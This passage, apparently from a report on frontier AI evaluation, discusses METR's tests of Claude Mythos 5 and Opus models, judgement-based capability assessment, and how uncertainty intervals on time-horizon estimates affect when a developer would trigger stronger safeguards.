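Sometimes evaluators have no score to compare with a threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to show one. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks." It based this on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes that a pass rate would not have described,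 such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

METR's later tests put more weight on that kind of judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threshold for automated research based only on tasks a program can mark would miss this weakness.

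A numerical threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a 50% horizon of eight hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but it was below eight on private tasks alone. A developer who acted only when the whole 95% interval was above eight hours would have waited, because the interval started at 5.3. A developer who acted when any part of the interval was above eight hours would have strengthened safeguards one model earlier, for Opus 4.5, because its interval extended past 20 hours even though its estimated horizon was under five.
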